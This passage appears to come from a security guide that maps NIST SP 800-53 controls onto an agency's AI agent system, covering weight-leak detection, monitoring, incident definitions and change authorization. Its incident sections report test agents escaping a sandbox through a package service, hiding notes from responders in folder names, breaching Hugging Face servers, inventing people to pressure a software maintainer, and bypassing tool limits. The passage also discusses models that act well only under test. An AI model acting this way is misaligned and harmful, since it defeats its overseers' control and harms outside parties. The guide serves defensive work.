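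### AU-13: looking for a copy that has escaped

AU-13 requires an organization to monitor chosen public sources, at an interval it sets, for evidence that someone has disclosed its information. If it finds any, it must notify the people it has named and take the actions it has planned. No baseline includes the control, and NIST's outline does not mention it. An enhancement, AU-13(3), requires tools that detect whether outsiders are copying the organization's information without permission.

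The obvious places to search for leaked weights are public collections of AI models and code-hosting sites. Searching for an identical file is not enough, because compressing the weights or training them a little further changes the file. Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks, marks in the weights that let the owner show where a leaked copy came from. They found watermarks effective and cheap compared with the other defenses they studied. The agency can also put a few invented records in its training data, such as the address of a supplier that doesn't exist. If a suspicious model on a public site can give that address, it probably came from the agency.

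Neither method recovers the weights or finds a copy that a thief keeps private. But the agency can use them to find out that it must warn the people in the records and change any passwords the model may have learned. Different watermarks for different copies could also narrow down the source of a leak, although this takes more work when nodes start from the same file 100 times a day.

### The plan's entries and how to test them

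| Control | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| SC-28, SC-28(1) and SC-28(3) | Encrypt the weights in the store, on node disks and in the backup. Keep the master key in hardware, and release a decryption key only to a registered node |
| Operating envelope | At most n + 2 copies of the weights |
| SC-7(10), prevention | At most 30 Mbit/s across all routes and 5 GB a day. When the allowance runs out, the network closes until a person reopens it |
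| SC-7(10), tests | Every 90 days, and before a new tool or address joins its list or the node limit rises |
| AU-13 | Search public model collections and code-hosting sites every week. Tell the system owner and the privacy office about any match within an hour |

Staff can run the exfiltration test without the real weights by putting a 6 GB file of random data on the nodes and trying to send it to a test address they control. With no other traffic, the transfer should run at 30 Mbit/s and stop after about 22 minutes, when it reaches the daily allowance. Staff run the test with four nodes and, on another day, with twenty. If the transfer is faster with twenty nodes, somebody has set the cap per node. Staff then repeat the test through each tool that can send data, since a route that nobody counted toward the total cap will show up as traffic above it.

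The test should also measure how long it takes someone to notice and cut the connection. One run should take place without warning the analysts who review the logs, so that the figure is realistic. If the response takes 20 hours, the agency can compare that with its 74 hours, and with the 11 hours that compression might leave.

A separate test checks whether the model reveals records in its answers. A tester with an ordinary employee's account gives the model partial details of the invented records and asks for the rest, as NIST's advice on extraction suggests. If the model supplies them, changing bandwidth settings won't prevent the leak. Staff can temporarily limit queries and filter answers, but a lasting fix requires removing the sensitive records from the training data and fine-tuning the published model again.

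## When the AI agent itself exceeds its authorization

The main dangers to an ordinary system are faults, mistakes and intruders. An AI agent may also exceed its limits when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking, because a forbidden step would help it finish its task. Dishonest or impatient employees do the same, but NIST did not design its baselines to address insider threats. Staff at the agency running the system therefore have to add insider controls and work out which of them make sense for software.

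### How far insider controls fit an agent

*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), a comment for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls such an agent a "synthetic insider threat". Its access is legitimate, so defenses at the network's edge do not stop it. It can gather data and passwords through many small, permitted steps, and no colleague will notice if it starts behaving oddly. Mallah adds that an agent capable enough to find its way around an organization can also, in principle, work out how the organization monitors it.

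| Control | Use against a dishonest employee | Does it fit the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2(12), account monitoring | Reports unusual use of an account | Yes, if staff define "unusual" for each type of task |
| AU-6, log review | Finds misuse after the fact | Yes, since the log can include every tool call and the reasoning the model wrote down |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Splits a sensitive job between two people | Only if the second party is a person or a different kind of check, because two sub-agents run on the same weights |
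| PS-4, personnel termination | Ends a person's access when the job ends | Partly; software can revoke credentials in seconds, but there is nobody to interview |
| PS-3, personnel screening | Checks a person's background before granting access | No |
| PS-8, personnel sanctions | Punishes people who break the rules | No |

AC-2(12) is only in the high baseline, so the agency adds it. A 3 a.m. login from another country is unusual for an employee, but an agent works at any hour on whichever node is free, so staff have to compare tasks of the same type. Suppose a complaint summary normally requires about 20 records and the alarm goes off at 60. An agent that reads 50 each time never triggers the alarm, but after 60 tasks it has read 3,000 records instead of 1,200. The agency therefore also sets a weekly limit. Mallah similarly advises treating a steady build-up of credentials and stored information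 as a warning sign, even if no single action has raised an alert.

Employee screening has no real equivalent for AI agents. The closest substitute is testing the model before deployment, but Mallah warns that a model able to recognize a test may behave well only until the test is over. Unlike an employer, though, the agency can run the agent through the same tasks a thousand times, vary the wording and the opportunities to exceed its authorization, and count how often it does so.

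### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were authorized to work on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They ran in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet, with some safeguards off so that the test would show their full ability. They could install software from an internal package service, which had its own connection to the internet.

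In May, during training, agents had begun leaving each other notes in that service, although they were supposed to work separately. From July 8, they used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. By July 13, they had run programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were looking for answers to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes.

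OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the package service failed on July 4, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They closed the route they had found, and the tests resumed on July 7. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access, and staff connected it to the Hugging Face incident the next day.

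Several controls failed together. The agents got out through the package service, which was meant to be a safe alternative to the internet. Until early July, many workloads had used the same credential for that service. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning), but did not run them on these evaluations. It found afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

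OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for every security objective. Independence can matter as much as the number of controls. If three controls each fail 5% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together in 1 in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If two of them depend on the same password and fail together, all three fail in 1 in 400 cases (0.05²). The agency should therefore give its enforcement point and its bandwidth cap separate administrator accounts.

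One agent held back because it reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. In the agency's design, only the policy engine can grant permission for a tool call, so a message from another agent cannot authorize one.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

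The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had turned off the developers' misuse filters. It had not specifically told the agents to leave people outside the test alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

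In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, and it cautions that a few events under such specific conditions do not show how likely this behavior is elsewhere.

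The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have caught the behavior sooner, but AISI had none. The evaluation also lacked the detailed network restrictions that AISI uses in its other evaluations.

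In some runs, the agent overstepped partly because a mistake in the task setup led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But other agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so a correct setup would not have prevented every case.

None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. AISI had given them internet access as a single permission, which covered both downloading a tool and writing to a stranger. The agency's grants for each task cover these two actions separately.

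### Anthropic's October report

Agents also exceed their authorization during ordinary office work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case in which the company's model, Claude, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

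The authorized tasks included web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as set and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network limits. It has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that security and monitoring are in place.

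Anthropic observed these cases in its own testing and use, but finding such events can take a long search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Staff found three of the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

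If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, it could not have found the January incident in August. The agency therefore sets the retention period for audit records (AU-11) to two years. The configuration error also gives the agency good reason to measure its network mode instead of trusting a settings file.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has added that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access during a task. When it flags either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

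The failures in all these incidents can be matched to controls in the catalog.

| What failed or was missing | Nearest SP 800-53 control | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: many workloads shared one credential | AC-2(9), conditions on shared accounts | No |
| OpenAI: early signs did not reach the people in charge of the response | IR-6, incident reporting | Yes |
| OpenAI: monitors did not cover these evaluations | SI-4, system monitoring | Yes |
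| AISI: agents had open internet access | SC-7(5), blocking traffic unless someone has approved it | Yes |
| AISI: nothing watched the evaluation as it ran | SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Yes |
| Anthropic: a network that staff believed closed was open | SI-6, checking that security functions work | No, only in high |
| AISI and Anthropic: instructions left out some limits | None | No |

NIST's baselines were not binding on these tests, and matching the failures to controls requires judgment. But four of the seven failures concern controls that every moderate-impact system should already have. OpenAI left its riskiest workload unmonitored, and an agency can do the same even if its plan lists SI-4, the system monitoring control.

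### What counts as a control incident

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the action need not affect anyone outside. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

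A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment may cause a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident. If the agent paid because of instructions an attacker planted, the agencies would consider the agent to have been instructed and not treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident.

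The NSA's October 20 press release uses a narrower description, actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The agency should use the full definition, because an action with no outside effect in itself can still be an early warning, as were the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May.

Staff often cannot tell at first whether an agent exceeded its authorization on its own or because someone planted an instruction in something it read. If the agent tries to send records to an unknown address, the enforcement point's log looks the same in both cases. Staff should therefore begin with steps that suit both, which are to suspend the task's grant, preserve the evidence, and then search what the agent had read for planted text.

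### Matching the joint practices to SP 800-53

The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, though some may also apply to organizations that deploy them. The first practice covers technical controls. Its items cite the Cybersecurity Framework, so the agency's staff have to find the SP 800-53 controls themselves. This is one reasonable match for items 1.1 to 1.8:

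| Item | Match in SP 800-53 | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Limit access to what the task needs | AC-6 | Yes |
| 1.2 Use infrastructure once, and keep agents to their intended channels | SI-14 (non-persistence) and AC-4 | Only AC-4 |
| 1.3 State the task's scope and limits in the agent's instructions | No match | No |
| 1.4 Find and restrict ways to persist, communicate without permission, copy weights or run a model unmonitored | Partial: SC-7(10), SC-31 and CM-8(3) | Only CM-8(3) |
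| 1.5 Use a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway | SC-7(5), SC-7(8) and SI-4(4) | Yes |
| 1.6 Define responses to set scenarios, and automate them | Partial: IR-8 and IR-4(1) | Yes |
| 1.7 Be able to block, contain or stop an agent quickly | IR-4 and IR-4(5) (automatic shutdown) | Only IR-4 |
| 1.8 Expect agents to find and exploit flaws often | Partial: RA-3, RA-5 and CA-8 (penetration testing) | RA-3 and RA-5 |

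Item 1.3 has no matching control because PL-4, the catalog's rules of behavior, applies to people. NIST, NSA and CISA cite no Framework code for it either. The agency can still adopt it as a local requirement. Software can generate both the enforcement point's rules and the agent's instructions from the existing task templates, so the two are consistent and the agent has at least been told about any rule that blocks it.

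SC-31 (covert channel analysis) is useful for item 1.4, even though the baselines omit it. When OpenAI's responders restricted the package service, the agents left messages there in folder names instead. An analysis of what one task can write and another can read might have found that channel. The agency should give each task its own working folder and check every service that several tasks share. The controls only partly match item 1.4 because none specifically covers running a model where nobody monitors it, although the agency's AC-20 entry prohibits outside AI models that the plan does not list.

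Item 1.8 is mostly an assumption for the risk assessment. Staff who would normally leave a minor misconfiguration until next month should consider what an agent that tries every possible way in could do with it today. The baseline controls help find such flaws, but the organization must decide how soon to fix them.

The incident response plan under IR-8 describes what the organization will do, while item 1.6 also calls for software that carries out some responses automatically. The agency adds a table of its own, with illustrative thresholds:

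| Event | Automatic response | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| One refused call | Return an error message | Nothing |
| Three refusals under the same rule in one task | Suspend the task's grant | Reads the log before restoring the grant |
| An attempt to change the enforcement point's rules or reach the key service | Stop the task and all its sub-agents | Investigates, and decides whether other tasks must stop |
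| Any effect outside its grant | Stop the agent and close the network | Finds the cause before a restart |

Under OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Mallah would go further and let monitors shut an agent down, because an agent can act faster than a person can respond. A task that makes a call every ten seconds makes 180 calls in half an hour. Because the agency has a low availability rating, it can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

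Under item 1.9, organizations should test these measures with both people and AI systems before relying on them. The item treats AI testers as suitable only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, which is a sensible condition after what happened in July.

### The filings to NIST on agent security

Before these incidents, NIST had asked for advice on securing agents, and it received over 80 substantive comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that commenters most often favored extending the existing frameworks over building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and the research center CSET were among those who wanted NIST to add overlays or profiles for agents to documents such as SP 800-53.

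Even so, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft and Anthropic both told NIST that the existing definitions of an incident do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Those definitions are in FISMA, the federal information security law, and SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide.

The objection is partly right. The first half of the definition covers events that jeopardize information or a system "without lawful authority", and an agent that makes a permitted call from its own account arguably has that authority. But the second half covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, so an agent that mails a record in breach of a written rule causes an incident even if its account is allowed to send mail.

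The gap is in harm that no written rule prohibits. If someone asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes 400 files that it had permission to delete, staff could argue under the older definition about whether anything reportable had happened. The October definition handles this case better because it includes implicit limits. An agency can close much of the gap itself by writing its task limits into policy.

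NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2, 2026) lists an update to SP 800-61 among the areas for future work. NIST's slides from the May workshop, *AI Incident Management*, propose one workstream for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) also considers frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for AI, because people may be unable to see why a system made a decision or to control its abnormal behavior.

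In a filing, Mallah makes a broader case for new guidance while accepting that SP 800-53 is a sound foundation for access control, logging and supply chain security. Mallah argues that existing frameworks assume that a system's outputs are predictable and that the ways to attack it are fixed. Mallah adds that the frameworks do not settle whose authority prevails among users, developers, platforms, agents and sub-agents, or address harmful behavior that emerges only when many agents interact.

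OpenAI's incident supports part of this. Its agents worked on separate tasks and pooled what they found, so monitoring each agent separately could have missed much of the danger. But the agents still needed a route to the internet and someone's credentials to reach Hugging Face, and the catalog has controls for both. On this evidence, the filers who favor extending SP 800-53 have the better case for an agency that must protect a system now, but the extension should include monitoring agents as a group.

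Many filers also agreed that a model's own refusal should not count as a control. Two research groups, CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, cited attacks that got past such defenses more than 90% of the time. Perplexity and CrowdStrike were among those who wanted at least one enforcement layer that runs outside the model and follows fixed rules. Mallah also opposed using a second AI model as the primary control, because it may be vulnerable to the same attacks.

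Such a model can still be a valuable supplement, as OpenAI's results with its monitors suggest. In its *NIST RFI* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, recommends faster work on AI monitoring because it is practical and could greatly improve security.

### What added controls can cover

Let C be everything the enforcement point would allow during a task, and I everything that the employee who set the task would accept. Added controls can block whatever is outside C, no matter what the model outputs, provided that nothing bypasses the enforcement point. The remaining risk is in

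C \ I,

the actions that are permitted but unwanted. Tailoring can make this set smaller by narrowing C. It cannot remove it, because someone would have to specify every acceptable step in advance, and an agent that chooses its own steps would then have little purpose.

A misleading summary is in C \ I. Suppose the agent summarizes complaints about a supplier and leaves out the worst ones. It has permission to read the complaints and save the summary, and only authorized people can open the file. The enforcement point cannot distinguish this summary from an honest one because both have the same effects.

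People can look for such cases by sampling. If the agent saves 40 documents a day, four of them are misleading, and an employee checks two at random against the records, the chance of catching at least one that day is

1 − (36/40 × 35/39) ≈ 19%.

Over 20 working days, it rises to almost 99%. These figures assume that the employee will recognize a misleading summary when they check one. Sampling limits how long the problem lasts, but some misleading summaries will already have influenced decisions.

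Better model behavior reduces the risk inside C, sometimes by a lot. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt (its standing instructions). The agency should use such measures. But if they reduced violations from one task in 100 to one in 10,000, an agent with 100 tasks a day would still commit one every 100 days on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than this would take about 30,000 independent trials without a violation, and the result would apply only if the model behaved the same way in use as in the tests.

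The agency supplements its baseline with AC-2(9), AC-2(12), IR-4(5), SI-6, SI-14, SC-31 and IR-4(6), the enhancement on insider incidents. In the authorization package, the agency also tells the official plainly that the agent could still misuse any permission it holds during a task, and that the agency relies on log review and sampling to detect misuse.

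## Deciding which changes need a new authorization

The agency's system will probably change the same day the official signs its authorization package. Most changes do not need the official's attention, but a few would take the system beyond what the official agreed to. The agency needs a quick way to tell which changes those are.

### The controls on change

CM-3 (configuration change control), in the moderate and high baselines, requires an organization to decide which types of change it will control. Staff then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it, and record the decision. CM-4 (impact analysis) requires staff to work out how a change would affect security before making it. CA-7 (continuous monitoring) requires the organization to choose what to measure, how often, and who receives the results. CM-4 and CA-7 are in all three baselines.

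CM-3 lets the agency choose which types of changes to control. Starting a ninth node doesn't change the agency's configuration record, so the agency can exclude node starts from CM-3. Otherwise staff would have to review about 100 of them a day.

Two enhancements in the moderate baseline add testing. CM-3(2) requires staff to test a change before they finish implementing it, and CM-4(2) requires them to check afterwards that the affected controls still work.

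### Ongoing authorization

An ordinary authorization has an end date. CA-6, the control on authorization, also requires the organization to update the authorization at an interval it chooses (CSF Tools, *CA-6*). Under ongoing authorization, the authorizing official drops the end date and uses current monitoring results to keep deciding whether the system stays authorized. NIST (2021) contrasts this with reauthorization, which is a decision made at a single point in time.

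SP 800-37 sets two conditions for ongoing authorization. The system must already have an initial authorization based on a complete review, and a monitoring program must check its controls rigorously and often enough. For a moderate-impact system, someone who meets the organization's independence requirements must produce and analyze the monitoring results. NIST warns that ongoing authorization is impractical if much of the monitoring is manual, and suggests that an organization may move one part of a system at a time. The agency could start with its nodes and network, which software can measure, and later move the parts that depend on employees checking the agent's summaries.

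Review triggers are either time-based or event-based. For the time-based trigger, the agency schedules a review every 90 days. An event-based trigger calls for an immediate review. NIST's examples include new threat information, a rise in the number of deficiencies, a breach of the organization's own thresholds and a change of authorizing official. A new official has to accept the risk personally, even if nothing in the system has changed.

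The list also includes significant changes, which NIST defines as those "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system." Its examples include new hardware platforms and modifications to controls, but these count only when they are likely to affect security or privacy. A change to the agency's log-review interval, which happens whenever the network opens, modifies a control but is not necessarily significant. NIST leaves organizations to set their own criteria for significant changes, and expects monitoring and ongoing authorization to handle most changes.

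The official can also write the operating envelope into the authorization's terms and conditions, which NIST describes as limits that the system owner must follow and that monitoring must verify. An official may rescind an authorization if the owner violates them. If the terms include the envelope, adding a twenty-first node breaches the authorization as well as a rule in the plan.

### What FedRAMP changed in 2026

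Cloud providers used to need the government's permission for many improvements to their services. Under the older process, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, agency officials must approve every change except routine recurring ones. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced wide support for an optional alternative, under which providers notify agencies instead of asking for approval.

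The alternative soon became a requirement. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of the rules launched on June 24, already applies to new 20x certifications and will apply to new certifications under the older route, Rev5, from January 1, 2027. The timetable is the same as for FedRAMP's boundary rules, except that existing Rev5 providers have a fixed grace period, which ends on June 1, 2027.

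| Type of change | When the provider notifies agencies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | Adding or removing capacity to meet demand |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
| Transformative | At least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 before, and within 5 after finishing and after verification | Adding an AI capability that trains on federal customer data |

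A move to a different certification class falls outside these rules and needs a new assessment. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change and supply the notices afterwards. On October 13, FedRAMP linked the change-classification rule to CM-4 and the emergency rule to IR-4(2), one of the 13 "dynamic" enhancements that no baseline includes.

The entry on capacity only partly supports the agency's decision to let nodes 5 to 20 start without review, because each of the agency's nodes can hold a copy of the weights. FedRAMP also treats updates to firewall rules as routine. That would be too lenient for the agency, because each new address on its allowlist is another route by which records and weights could leave.

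Providers classify their own changes, but they must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. If one of the agent's tools relied on a cloud AI service, the agency might not learn of a new model until two weeks after the provider added it. The agency should therefore send such a service the same test requests every day and investigate if the answers change.

### The Defense Department's continuous authorization

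The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) lets a system keep its authorization without an expiry date as long as its staff maintain a real-time picture of its risk. The system needs continuous monitoring of its controls, the ability to respond to attacks in real or near real time, and an approved method of developing software. The department's chief information security officer must approve this status, so the system's own official cannot grant it alone.

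The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* add that the system must already have an authorization, with no findings rated high or very high. Its monitoring must include automated triggers based on approved thresholds. Applicants describe every control gate, a checkpoint that stops software that fails a test, and demonstrate each one or provide screenshots. If a problem exceeds the thresholds, a review can end in revocation of the continuous authorization. The system may then return to its original authorization if the previous official agrees.

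The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Risk Management* page directs the department's AI teams to these criteria. Both use cases in the criteria concern teams that continually build and release software, so an AI team must decide for itself what threshold a retrained model should meet. The agency can still borrow the idea of a fallback. If its monitoring fails, the system returns to four nodes, with the network closed and the database tool off, until staff repair the monitoring.

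The Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct on September 24, 2025. The department criticized the previous framework for relying on static checklists and promised a "constant ATO (authorization to operate) posture". The announcement lists five phases and ten principles but gives no test for which changes need a new authorization. In July 2026, the department's online library still listed the 2022 memo, the criteria and the older risk management instruction.

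A newer Pentagon instruction took effect on September 8, 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that it requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to security-critical functions. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction does not bind the agency, but the agency applies the approval rule to its own enforcement point, key service and autoscaler.

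### Three classes of change

The agency first checks whether each change would alter anything the official approved, such as a limit, a list or a software version. If not, the system makes the change and logs it. Otherwise, staff check whether the change meets every condition of a type of change that the official approved in advance. If it does, it goes into service once it passes the tests for that type. All other changes, including any that staff cannot classify, stay blocked until the official decides.

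| Change | Class | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Demand rises and a twelfth node starts | Logged | The autoscaler checks and registers the node |
| The folder tool gets a new version with the same effects | Retested | Grants that depend on the tool stay suspended until the new version passes |
| Staff fine-tune the model again on new records rated moderate or lower | Retested | Staff repeat the memorization test and a set of ordinary tasks before restoring grants |
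| A service with an existing agreement needs one more address | Retested | Staff repeat the exfiltration test, and the address expires after 90 days |
| Staff want to add a thirteenth tool | Blocked | The official decides after seeing the tool's effects, agreement and test results |
| A job needs a twenty-first node | Blocked | The autoscaler refuses, and the job waits or runs on 20 |

CM-4 still applies to the retested changes. Staff analyze each type of change once, in detail, and software then checks that each new change fits its type. Each change's record links to the analysis of its type and to the change's own test results, which the agency can cite if an assessor objects that CM-4 requires an analysis of every change. This defense is weak for a type as broad as "minor updates", so each type needs conditions that software or a clerk can check.

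Retraining a model on similar records is an approved type of change, but it is blocked if the new training data or the memorization test results would raise the system's impact rating. Switching to a different published model is also blocked, because earlier tests provide little evidence of what the new model will do with 12 tools.

Some agents change without anyone installing an update. Shajari describes systems that refine their own instructions, skills and memory as they work, and argues that they should not keep their old authority merely because their identity is the same. The agency prevents such changes by erasing the agent's notes after each task. If it later allowed lasting memory, it would have to save each version of that memory and treat it as a model update.

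A single request should show the official everything that approving a twenty-first node involves. The limit on copies of the weights would rise from 22 to 23, and the interval between log reviews with the network closed would fall from 4.8 hours to about 4.6. The agency must also repeat its exfiltration test before the limit rises.

### What the saved hours cost

Suppose staff propose 30 changes a week to the approved versions, lists and settings. At two hours of analysis each, they need

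30 × 2 = 60 hours.

If 27 of a week's 30 changes match approved types, only the other three need individual analysis. At two hours each, the analyses take 6 hours instead of 60, which saves 54 hours a week. Writing five types at 40 hours each would take 200 hours, which the agency would recover in less than four weeks, not counting the time spent running and maintaining the tests.

In return, the agency accepts that nobody individually examines those 27 weekly changes, or 1,404 a year. If one in 200 has a flaw that an analyst would have found but the tests miss, about seven flawed changes go into service each year. The official should see that estimate next to the hours saved. Flaws can also cluster, because a mistake in the definition of a type of change affects every change of that type.

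The agency can spend some of the saved time looking for such mistakes. Each week an analyst picks three of the 27 changes at random and analyzes them in full, which brings the total to 12 hours. If a faulty type accounts for five of the 27, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (22/27 × 21/26 × 20/25) ≈ 47%.

Over four weeks it rises to about 92%, assuming that the analyst recognizes the fault.

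Full analysis is less thorough in practice than one would expect from the 60-hour figure. An agency with one analyst has only 40 hours a week, or 80 minutes for each of 30 changes, and a new tool would get no more time than a routine patch. If the agency uses approved types of change, the analyst can spend a whole day on the new tool.

### Testing the envelope without testing every state

The 12 tools and the network mode make 13 on/off settings, which have 8,192 possible combinations. An assessor running 20 tests a day would need about 410 working days to try them all.

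Some faults appear whenever two settings are in a particular combination, whatever the other settings are. There are 78 pairs of settings, and each pair has four combinations: both on, both off, and either one on alone. Seven tests can cover all 312 combinations.

These seven tests cover all four on/off combinations of any two settings. In test 1, every setting is off. In tests 2 to 7, each setting is off in two tests and on in the other four, and no two settings are off in the same pair of tests. Any two settings are both on in at least two of these six tests, because each is off in only two. Each is also on at least once while the other is off, because their pairs of "off" tests differ.

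There are 15 ways to choose two tests out of six, so the method works for up to 15 settings. Mathematicians call such sets of tests covering arrays, and published tables confirm that seven is the minimum number of tests for 11 to 15 on/off settings, since six tests are enough for at most ten. Katona proved the underlying result in 1973, and Kleitman and Spencer proved it independently that year.

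That leaves room for a fourteenth setting, so the assessor includes the node count at its two limits, 4 and 20.

| Setting | Tests in which it is off, closed or at 4 nodes |
|---|---|
| Database tool | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Network | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Node count | 1, 6 and 7 |
| The other 11 tools | 1, and for each tool a different pair from 2-4, 2-5, 2-6, 2-7, 3-4, 3-5, 3-6, 3-7, 4-6, 4-7 and 5-6 |

The tests need one adjustment to fit the agency's envelope. Tests 6 and 7 call for the database tool to be on while the network is open, which the enforcement point must refuse. A refused test never reaches its intended state, so its other settings go untested. The assessor therefore runs each of these two tests twice, once with the database tool off and once with the network closed. The resulting nine runs cover every permitted pair. A tenth run requests the forbidden pair to check that the enforcement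 point refuses it.

In every run, a script sends the same permitted and forbidden requests to each tool, and the assessor compares the enforcement point's decisions with the plan. The assessor still has to test the envelope's other limits and check that the system moves between states correctly, including whether the software erases the agent's files before the network opens.

The nine runs can miss a fault that needs three settings at once. Suppose the code runner can read a file from the folder tool, compress it into a form the enforcement point does not recognize, and pass it to the mail tool. The leak requires all three tools, so a run with only two would look safe. Any three on/off settings have eight combinations, so seven tests miss at least one combination for every trio. The repeated runs change only the database tool and the network, so they add no new combinations for trios of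 other tools. The assessor should add tests for the trios that look most dangerous, starting with those whose tools can read, transform and send data.

Pairwise testing is harder to apply to an agent that adapts, because the method assumes that a fault will show up whenever its settings are present. That assumption is reasonable for the enforcement point, but the agent may ignore a tool in one run and misuse it in the next. If it misuses a particular combination in one run out of 50, a single run has a 98% chance of showing no misuse. Seeing the misuse at least once with 95% probability takes about 150 independent runs of that combination, or 1,350 for all nine combinations. The agent could also adapt and behave differently outside the test, so the agency needs continued sampling as well as these trials.

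### How the scheme fails

| Failure | Sign | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misreads the state | Two independent measurements disagree | Apply the stricter controls at once, and return to the fallback state if the disagreement lasts more than a minute |
| Controls change later than the state | The log shows tool calls after a change of state but before the new controls applied | Tighten controls before a riskier state begins, and relax them only after a safer one is confirmed |
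| The envelope gradually widens | The current lists and limits differ more and more from the signed ones | Let additions expire, and block further ones after a fixed number |

If the sensor misreads the state, every later step can work correctly and still produce the wrong result. The separate count of outbound traffic can reveal the error, but the fallback should not depend on the monitor either, so the software closes the network through a switch that the faulty sensor does not control.

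Even a short delay can matter when many tasks are running. Twenty nodes can handle 160 tasks at once. If each task makes a tool call every ten seconds and the system takes a minute to notice a change, the agent can make 960 calls under the old controls. Faster monitoring reduces that number, but changing the controls first works better. The enforcement point turns off the database tool, starts the 15-minute review schedule and confirms both before the network opens. If either confirmation is missing, the network stays closed. This works for changes the system makes itself, but when a change comes from outside, such as a newly discovered flaw in a tool, the agency has to suspend the tool first and investigate afterwards.

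Gradual widening is the hardest of these failures to notice, because people approve every step. At two new addresses a week, the allowlist gains 104 in a year. Test results can drift in the same way. Suppose staff accept a retrained model if it scores no more than 1% worse than the previous version on a safety test. After 12 monthly updates, the model could pass every time and still score about 11% worse than the one the official approved.

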